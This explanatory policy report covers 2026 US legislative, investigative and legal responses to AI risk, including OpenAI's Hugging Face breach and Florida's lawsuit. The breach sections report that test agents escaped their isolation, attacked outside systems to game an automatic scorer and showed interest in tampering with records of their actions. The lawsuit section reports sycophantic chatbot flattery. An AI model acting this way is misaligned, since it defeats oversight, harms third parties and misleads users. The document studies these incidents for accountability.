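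Some Democrats were unimpressed. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker liked the idea of a select committee because it would save other committees' staff from learning about AI.

### Which responses were already on their way?

Some of what happened in September had started earlier, so Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit. The 51 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August had already called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, but as a minority they needed House Speaker Mike Johnson's help (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

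California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. The post can't have prompted the laws, because the legislature had to pass them before Newsom could sign them. They create state systems to certify the evaluators and register the auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Toner and Saunders had asked Congress for something similar in 2024.

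The main Senate negotiations probably began before the post too. Two days after the post appeared, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week, and senators rarely get that far in two days. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, was working on the bill with Klobuchar.

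Their draft would have given AI companies a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked them to prove they were doing so, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also have stopped a model it considered unsafe, and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

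*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators soon disagreed about how far to go. Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year. By 16 September, almost no chance remained of passing anything before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

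AI companies moved faster than Congress. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators a place inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would match this. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Lau and colleagues report these steps alongside new disclosures about agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, so the resignation was only one of the pressures on the companies.

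Four people who paid for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over the slowdown, arguing that competitors break antitrust law when they agree to slow down together. If a judge agreed, the companies might need a new statute before they could coordinate a pause without legal risk.

### Two bills stopped by one senator each

Two senators tried to skip the usual process by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects.

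Kennedy tried first, in mid-September, with his AI Emergency Button Act. He cited safety, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), a sympathetic article on a conservative site, reported that Paul pointed to the bill's risks and wanted to understand AI regulation better first.

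On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to advance his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

A bill can still pass after an objection, but its sponsor has to find time for debate and, in most cases, 60 votes. Paul gave a fair reason for refusing to pass a new kind of regulation in an afternoon. Cruz's objection is harder to assess because he was negotiating a rival bill and may have wanted Congress to pass that one instead.

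### Kokotajlo testifies on 30 September

Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which held a hearing on 30 September about AI agents that hack into other systems. The five witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and the heads of two groups that test AI models, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

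Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings produce no sworn answers that anyone can check. In 1994, all seven tobacco executives appeared after Wyden said he would support subpoenas.

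Kokotajlo's position differed from Saunders's in 2024 because he had left OpenAI two years before testifying and had not seen the 2026 incidents from inside. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he told the senators that about a thousand agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, that there had been several such swarms, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. He also complained that METR had been able to investigate only one incident and had spent just six days at the company. Painter was better placed than Kokotajlo to confirm the claim about METR.

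Kokotajlo's best evidence about daily life at OpenAI was a quotation from Dan Selsam, a prominent researcher there, who had recently written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam was describing his own work, which makes the remark more useful than another forecast, although he didn't make it under oath.

Kokotajlo offered, as a personal guess, about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. He feared that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing, and that the systems might hide their mistakes.

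Kokotajlo asked for much more openness from AI companies and for a large change in how they use their computing power. Recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of it for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to about 10 percent and using the rest for customers and safety research. He wanted the government to intervene because the companies had agreed to slow down but had not yet done so in any meaningful way.

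This proposal depends heavily on Kokotajlo's forecast. Outside testing would be worthwhile even if AI improved slowly, but taking most of the computing power away from research would be a serious mistake if automating that research turned out to be safe. Kokotajlo could reply that the freed computers would lower prices for customers, but that would make up for only part of the lost research.

Hobbhahn wanted a law that put evaluators inside companies while the companies developed and used new models. Amodei had just promised to do this voluntarily. In 2024, Mitchell had suggested a version in which government staff would sign secrecy agreements and inspect a company's work from within.

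The day before the hearing, Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to them. Kokotajlo's testimony therefore didn't prompt the bill, but the hearing gave Hawley a chance to promote it.

Under Hawley's version, a victim would have to show that the company had been reckless. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. An insider's testimony that managers knew about a danger and ignored it would matter much more under Hawley's version than under strict liability. Ohm also warned that some hacking laws require proof of intent, which is an awkward test for an AI agent.

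### New York City gets the companies to appear

Five days later, on 5 October, the New York City Council heard from both insiders and AI companies at the same event, which the Senate hearing had not done. The council met as a committee of all 51 members for the first time since 2022. Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, called testimony under subpoena a rarity for the council.

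The office of Julie Menin, the council's speaker, also threatened companies with subpoenas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then agreed to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had agreed earlier. The council subpoenaed Musk's AI company when it didn't respond to requests.

None of the companies planned to send a chief executive. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the other three chose policy staff. Gioino reported that the companies could not say how big the risk was. That may well have been true, but it left no company estimate to compare with the insiders' estimates.

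Turner gave the most specific account. He had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that, he said, had no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He sent Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Google could confirm or dispute each of these steps. Turner also put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, but his account of the contract does little to support that estimate.

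Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. His first-hand evidence was that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." Selsam had written much the same about his own work at OpenAI. Two researchers' accounts of the same habit are better evidence than either one's forecast, and a regulator could test them by comparing how much code a company adds with how much of it a person reviews.

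Menin's bills had been public for at least ten days before the witnesses spoke, and the council had called the hearing to consider them. The testimony therefore didn't produce the bills, though it could help pass or change them. One bill would give whistleblowers a share of any fine that resulted from their report. Others would let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances, and would require outside checks on some systems before anyone could use them in the city.

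A city also has limited power over a model that a company trains in another state. It can control which systems people use locally and penalize companies that break its rules. The Cruz–Klobuchar draft might have removed even that power, since a federal law that overrides state AI rules could easily cover city rules too.

### Where the bills stood

The table gives the last reported position of each proposal before Congress broke for the election or, for New York, at the October hearing.

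| Proposal | What it would do | When it began | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests advanced AI | September 2025, from an older framework | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Probably before Coxon resigned | Talks at a standstill |
| Kennedy bill | Emergency "kill switch" | By mid-September 2026 | Paul blocked fast passage |
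| Warner bill | AI risk management and security | By late September 2026 | Cruz blocked fast passage |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Off switch that a person can use | Before Coxon resigned | No House vote planned before the election |
| Trahan–Obernolte Frontier Act | Broad federal regulation of AI | Before Coxon resigned | No House vote planned before the election |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced AI; ban superintelligence | After Coxon resigned | Announced |
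| Hawley liability bill | Companies pay for reckless design | After Coxon resigned, before the 30 September hearing | Announced |
| New York City package | Whistleblower rewards, right to sue, outside checks | By 25 September 2026 | Under consideration |

Only the two federal bills listed as announced clearly came after Coxon's post. He led the sponsors of the others to push harder. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the warnings had revived existing proposals, including the House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

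When Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, they stressed the recent attacks by AI agents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The companies had admitted the attacks, so a skeptical senator could dismiss them much less easily than Coxon's prediction.

More proposals followed in early October, when the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks and a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

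### The case against new laws

President Trump rejected the warnings, writing on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX." He argued that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, and that China was doing nothing to hold its industry back. Johnson had taken a milder line the day before, telling CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of agreement in Congress to Trump's opposition.

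Republicans at Hawley's hearing raised competition with China more than any other argument. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to remain competitive because the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but didn't want to fall behind. If Chinese companies would build the same systems a few months later, slowing American companies might do little to reduce the danger and leave a rival government with the advantage.

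Toner had answered this in 2024, saying that China already regulated its AI companies quite heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and limits on buying advanced chips. She also thought that light rules could help American companies by making customers trust AI more. Saunders added that poor security could let a foreign government obtain the best American models, ending the lead that opponents of regulation wanted to protect. These are good replies to an argument against any regulation, but they are less convincing as a defense of a long pause, which could let a competitor catch up.

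Trump and Johnson preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed one at the White House. Lau and colleagues report that the companies committed to internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. As written, the agreement covers much of what Toner and Saunders had requested.

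Trump called the agreement "morally binding," which suggests that no one could sue a company for ignoring it. As an example of what can go wrong, Harris had told the Senate that Facebook chose to show people fewer viral videos in 2018 and lost viewers to TikTok. Facebook and Instagram later went back to promoting much the same kind of video to win them back. An AI company that spends months on an audit while its competitors release new models could face the same temptation.

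The unnamed Democrat's separate complaint about extreme predictions is reasonable, because Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo gave probabilities without a method that legislators could check. But a case for testing AI systems can rest instead on break-ins that companies have already admitted and on what insiders have seen of their own companies' habits.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control and gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Until then, Casar and his colleagues can send OpenAI more questions but can't make it answer. Afterward, a House committee could subpoena the logs that OpenAI left out of its August reply and the employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring.

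The new majority's plans for AI companies are less clear than its powers. Hendrix and Jackson keep a list of technology investigations lawmakers have promised. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department after the chipmaker reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. That inquiry, into alleged business misconduct and abuse of power, could occupy committee staff who might otherwise investigate how AI companies test their models.

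Other Democrats had talked about safety before the election. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress. Lieu and Gallego wanted a select committee, but in September Jeffries had not decided whether to create one. Some members worried that it would clash with existing committees over who was in charge of AI.

Senior minority members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, so the Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong may soon run a committee. Insiders who want a friendly subpoena could also ask the chair of a select committee on AI, if one were created.

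Hawley, who has been the most active Republican on AI safety, will lose his chairmanship on the same day, and with it the power to call hearings. If he becomes the subcommittee's senior Republican, he could still help by agreeing to subpoenas, which a Democratic chair can often then issue without a committee vote. If a company refuses to comply, though, Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a committee might have to spend months in court instead.

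Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A new version would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Democrats will be able to call AI insiders and executives to testify without his permission, but they will probably need Republican votes to pass laws based on the testimony.

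## Who investigates an AI accident, and can insiders be heard?

The United States has no official body that investigates AI accidents as the Rogers Commission investigated Challenger. The clearest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated itself and let three outsiders study part of the incident. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before the break-in, but the public learned of their warnings from a newspaper.

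### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. One was an unreleased research model and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

The agents got around both limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible test tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it.

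Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems three days later and admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company shut the service down, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the new attack began.

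OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the message board's significance. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

The decisions to keep testing in June and to resume in July are the closest equivalent to the decision to launch Challenger. An official investigator would want to know who made them and what those people had heard. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

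### What OpenAI let METR see

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, eight days after disclosing its role. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent Ryan Greenblatt. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behavior, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the problem.

OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs.

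The investigators didn't cover how the behavior arose in training either. This was a serious gap, because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The public has only OpenAI's account of the role training played.

The investigators' first visit lasted two days. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and let them read about 1,300 agent transcripts instead of about 285. They spoke with nine researchers but couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently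 listed what such investigators need, including the ability to run every model involved.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view without question. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they couldn't rule out lying.

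METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings before publication. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they had flagged.

They also admitted that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of their judgment calls during editing. They stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't need an invitation, and so wouldn't have this concern.

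### Was six days enough?

Kokotajlo complained to the Senate on 30 September that METR's visit lasted six days and covered a single incident. He compared it to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

METR's account confirms his facts, but its investigators were much more positive about the arrangement. They thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI also tripled their time on site after they raised problems with the data.

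OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Kokotajlo directly. Josh Hawley had made a similar complaint in a letter three weeks earlier, saying that the outside investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That doesn't address the objection that outsiders couldn't check most of what OpenAI had found.

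As Platformer pointed out, nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much. The company deserves some credit for doing so, but without a requirement, the next company to have an accident could let no outsiders in.

### The employees' emails

The New York Times made the two employees' warnings public on 29 September. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' version of the article, says the employees had emailed top executives. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives put the release schedule first, and the two said the company added no security measures afterward. The employees spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter.

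OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting concerns, and had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

The reporters had seen the emails, so the story doesn't rely only on two people's memories. But the emails aren't public, and a general worry about monitoring is not a prediction that agents would break into another company.

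OpenAI's own later work partly supports the employees. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on 29 October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, since OpenAI knew by then what to look for, but it suggests that better monitoring could have helped.

The emails also complicate OpenAI's explanation that its incident leaders hadn't grasped what the agents were doing. If senior executives heard a broader warning and went ahead anyway, better reporting lines won't fix the problem. The Rogers Commission and the House committee disagreed about NASA in much the same way. METR couldn't have settled the matter because its agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the emails would have been out of scope even if one of the nine researchers had brought them up.

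No official body is publicly known to have questioned the two employees. Their anonymity may not protect them much from OpenAI, since the executives who received the emails know who sent them. A committee with subpoena power could demand the emails without naming the senders. It might also want to hear from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, because employees told the Times that these two made most day-to-day security decisions.

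### How the inquiries compare with 1986

| | Rogers Commission | OpenAI's inquiry | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Appointed by the President | Company investigated itself, with outside advisers checking key findings | Outsiders, working within limits agreed with OpenAI |
| Power to compel | President's order bound federal agencies, but not Thiokol | An employer's authority over its staff | None |
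| Access to staff | More than 160 people interviewed | Its own employees | Nine researchers |
| Publication | Report and hearing transcripts | Report written by OpenAI | 91-page report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Duty to answer | NASA had 30 days to explain how it would carry out the recommendations | None; OpenAI wrote its own plan | None |

The commission had no subpoena power either, so the difference in legal powers is smaller than it looks. Thiokol's managers probably cooperated because their company depended on NASA, and NASA had to obey the President. OpenAI faced less pressure like this and could decide what outsiders saw.

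The two inquiries differed even more in the range of witnesses than in the number. METR had asked to speak with researchers who were investigating the breach, while the commissioners questioned engineers in the same room as the managers who had overruled them. McDonald could correct the account given by Mulloy, the NASA manager, because he was in the room when Mulloy gave it. None of the three outsiders at OpenAI had the job of comparing a worried employee's account with an executive's.

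The last row of the table may matter most. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security, monitoring, training and incident response, which are sensible first steps. But no outside body can order it to keep those promises, as Reagan could order NASA to act.

### Must a company report an accident?

Officials can't investigate an accident they don't know about. At the September hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies might never publicly report many incidents involving AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

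California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody.

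The breach might still qualify under a provision about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR's findings make this arguable. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, but in the reasoning that the investigators saw, the agents were always trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state's public-records law doesn't cover these reports.

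The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. The Next Web noted that this may not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI kept it for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, ran only about 5 percent of the agents. Regulators could therefore have a clear right to hear about only a small part of the attack.

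### An accident investigator for AI

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the investigator could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had OpenAI's consent.

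Companies could object that investigators would expose trade secrets or open a federal investigation into every small failure. The proposal partly addresses these objections by protecting certain confidential information, allowing investigations only after specified kinds of incidents and assigning them to one agency. Companies expecting a subpoena might also be more guarded, which is a harder problem. METR got access to OpenAI while the company's own inquiry was still going on, and lawyers might have delayed a compulsory visit.

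The transportation board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. An AI investigator would need someone with a similar duty to respond, but no federal agency has general authority over AI models. Congress could instead require the companies to respond, so that they would at least have to explain publicly why they had rejected a recommendation.

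### Auditors, evaluators and committees

The outside auditors and review committee promised in the September White House accord could catch weak monitoring before an accident, which no accident investigator can do. But courts probably can't enforce the accord, so a company that kept an auditor out might risk little more than bad publicity.

California's new system for certifying AI evaluators can help the public tell a competent evaluator from one that is just friendly to the company. But METR's problem in August was getting access, and certified evaluators would have the same problem unless companies were required to let them in.

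A congressional committee could come closest to what the Rogers Commission did, because it can question witnesses under oath and publish what it learns. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to look for systemic failures, with the goal of regulating. The select committee that some Democrats want would be temporary and could concentrate on AI. A joint committee, like the one on atomic energy that heard the three General Electric engineers in 1976, would have members from both chambers, so insiders might not have to testify twice.

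Committees tend to look for blame as well as causes. In the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office, House members called for an investigation of the company's "culpability" as well as the incident. Congress can legitimately ask who is to blame, but the question gives employees who made mistakes a reason to say as little as possible. The transportation board leaves others to determine legal fault, and an AI investigator could do the same.

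### Who could hear an insider in confidence?

California's attorney general is the best existing choice for an employee who wants to make a report and is covered by SB 53. The law protects her from retaliation and exempts her report from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services also takes incident reports from the public, but SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't name it as a recipient, so an employee who reported there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

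EU authorities have a stronger duty of secrecy. They generally can't reveal a whistleblower's identity without her consent, except where an investigation or court case makes it necessary. The European Commission also accepts anonymous reports of AI Act violations through an online tool.

Congress can hear insiders privately, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs has a contact page for whistleblowers on its website. But members of Congress decide what to publish later, and until the federal whistleblower bill passes, an AI employee who talks to them could lose her job without a clear remedy.

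Auditors and certified evaluators could promise to keep a source's name secret, but that wouldn't stop an employer from firing the source. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

Arnold and Llerena's investigator could offer witnesses confidentiality if Congress wrote it into the law. Their proposal protects a company's secrets, which is different from protecting a witness's name. In aviation, a separate NASA system protects names. Since 1976 it has collected confidential reports of hazards and near misses, but not accidents, from pilots and other aviation workers, and removed their names before sharing what it learns. A similar system for AI would have suited the two OpenAI employees, who were worried about monitoring months before the breach.

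## Could lawsuits do for AI insiders what they did for tobacco insiders?

Lawsuits have produced sworn evidence from people who worked at or helped run AI companies, and at least one state has used it. But the tobacco settlement also depended on medical bills that states could add up, and the worst harms that AI insiders predict haven't happened and may never happen. A state therefore has a better chance of proving that an AI company deceived the public, or of getting a judge to stop dangerous conduct, than of collecting damages for those harms.

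### Florida sues OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Four allege violations of the state's consumer law, which bans unfair, unconscionable and deceptive business practices. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means harming the health or safety of a community. The state wants a jury trial, damages, permanent court orders and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer law.

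The most serious Florida example is a shooting at Florida State University in 2025 that killed two people and injured six. The state says the gunman learned from ChatGPT when the student union was busy and, minutes before the attack, how his handgun worked. Other examples, from Texas, Maine and British Columbia, may help show that OpenAI knew about a pattern, but they don't involve injuries to Floridians.

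OpenAI has said it wasn't responsible for the shooting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). It is cooperating with a separate criminal investigation, which Florida opened in April after prosecutors read the gunman's chats. That investigation could lead some OpenAI employees to refuse to answer questions in the civil case, as Thomas Osdene of Philip Morris did in Minnesota.

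### Secondhand insiders

The complaint relies heavily on insiders, but Florida found most of what they said in magazines, podcasts and the records of another lawsuit. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations on "information and belief."

Much of this evidence is about Altman's honesty with his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wrote to the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying." Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said he had misled the board. In 2023, according to the complaint, Altman told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model didn't need a safety review. When asked about this, the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression."

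Florida's consumer law is about misleading customers, which is different from misleading a board. The evidence could still help show that executives knew about dangers and ignored them, which matters for gross negligence and the size of any penalty.

Evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is more useful because it concerns a product that people used. The complaint says OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, tested the model for one week instead of several months, and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. It also says Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, was using GPT-4o.

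A jury would still have to decide whether more testing would have prevented any particular death. Florida blames GPT-4o's tendency to agree with and flatter users, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." But OpenAI was describing an update from April 2025, almost a year after the launch, so a longer test in 2024 might not have caught the problem.

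Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, supplied a different kind of evidence by studying the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Because Adler did the analysis after leaving OpenAI and used a customer's records, another expert could repeat it without access to company secrets.

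### The request to stop new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The injunction would also restrict how OpenAI collects children's data and describes ChatGPT's safety, and limit the chatbot's use of human-sounding language and its attempts to prolong conversations.

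To support its request for an order to halt ChatGPT development, Florida cited the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the incidents investigated so far weren't known to have caused real-world harm (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

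The attacks OpenAI has admitted are better evidence than a former employee's prediction, because the company can't easily deny them. But they don't show what executives knew beforehand. The New York Times published the two employees' warnings about weak monitoring on 29 September, one day after Florida filed its request.

Florida also used OpenAI's own words. Altman had endorsed a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the request. The state argued that OpenAI and Altman had "asked the government to tie them to the mast." Lau and colleagues report that on the day Florida filed, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

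OpenAI could argue that its pause makes an order unnecessary. Florida would answer that the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves," and that state policies should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. He has a point about the industry, since an order against OpenAI alone would let its competitors keep going.

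The wording of the order would also be a problem. A judge would have to specify who sets the guardrails, what makes them independent and when a revised model counts as a new one. Without those details, OpenAI wouldn't know how to obey the order and the judge couldn't fairly punish it for disobeying.

### Back to state court

OpenAI had moved the lawsuit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the case raised a federal question because Florida accused it of violating a federal law on children's online privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and that it mentioned the privacy rules to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

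Florida won that argument in September, when a federal judge sent its case back to state court. The judge found that the federal court had no jurisdiction and that complete preemption did not apply, according to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Complete preemption is a rare doctrine that treats a state claim as a federal one because federal law fully controls the subject. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong, and the company can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

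The court does not appear to have ruled on the request for an injunction by early December. If the case survives, Florida can use discovery to get evidence it now knows only from press reports. It could demand the two employees' emails and question the executives who received them. It could also subpoena Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in the fall, and ask what he told the outside investigators at METR.

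OpenAI may also claim that the Constitution protects ChatGPT's replies as speech. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University is fighting that defense in her own lawsuit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the defense succeeded, it would weaken Florida's claims about what the chatbot said more than those about how OpenAI advertised it.

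### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Florida could quote sworn testimony because Elon Musk had already sued OpenAI. Musk, who helped found and fund the company, accused its leaders of breaking their promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit.

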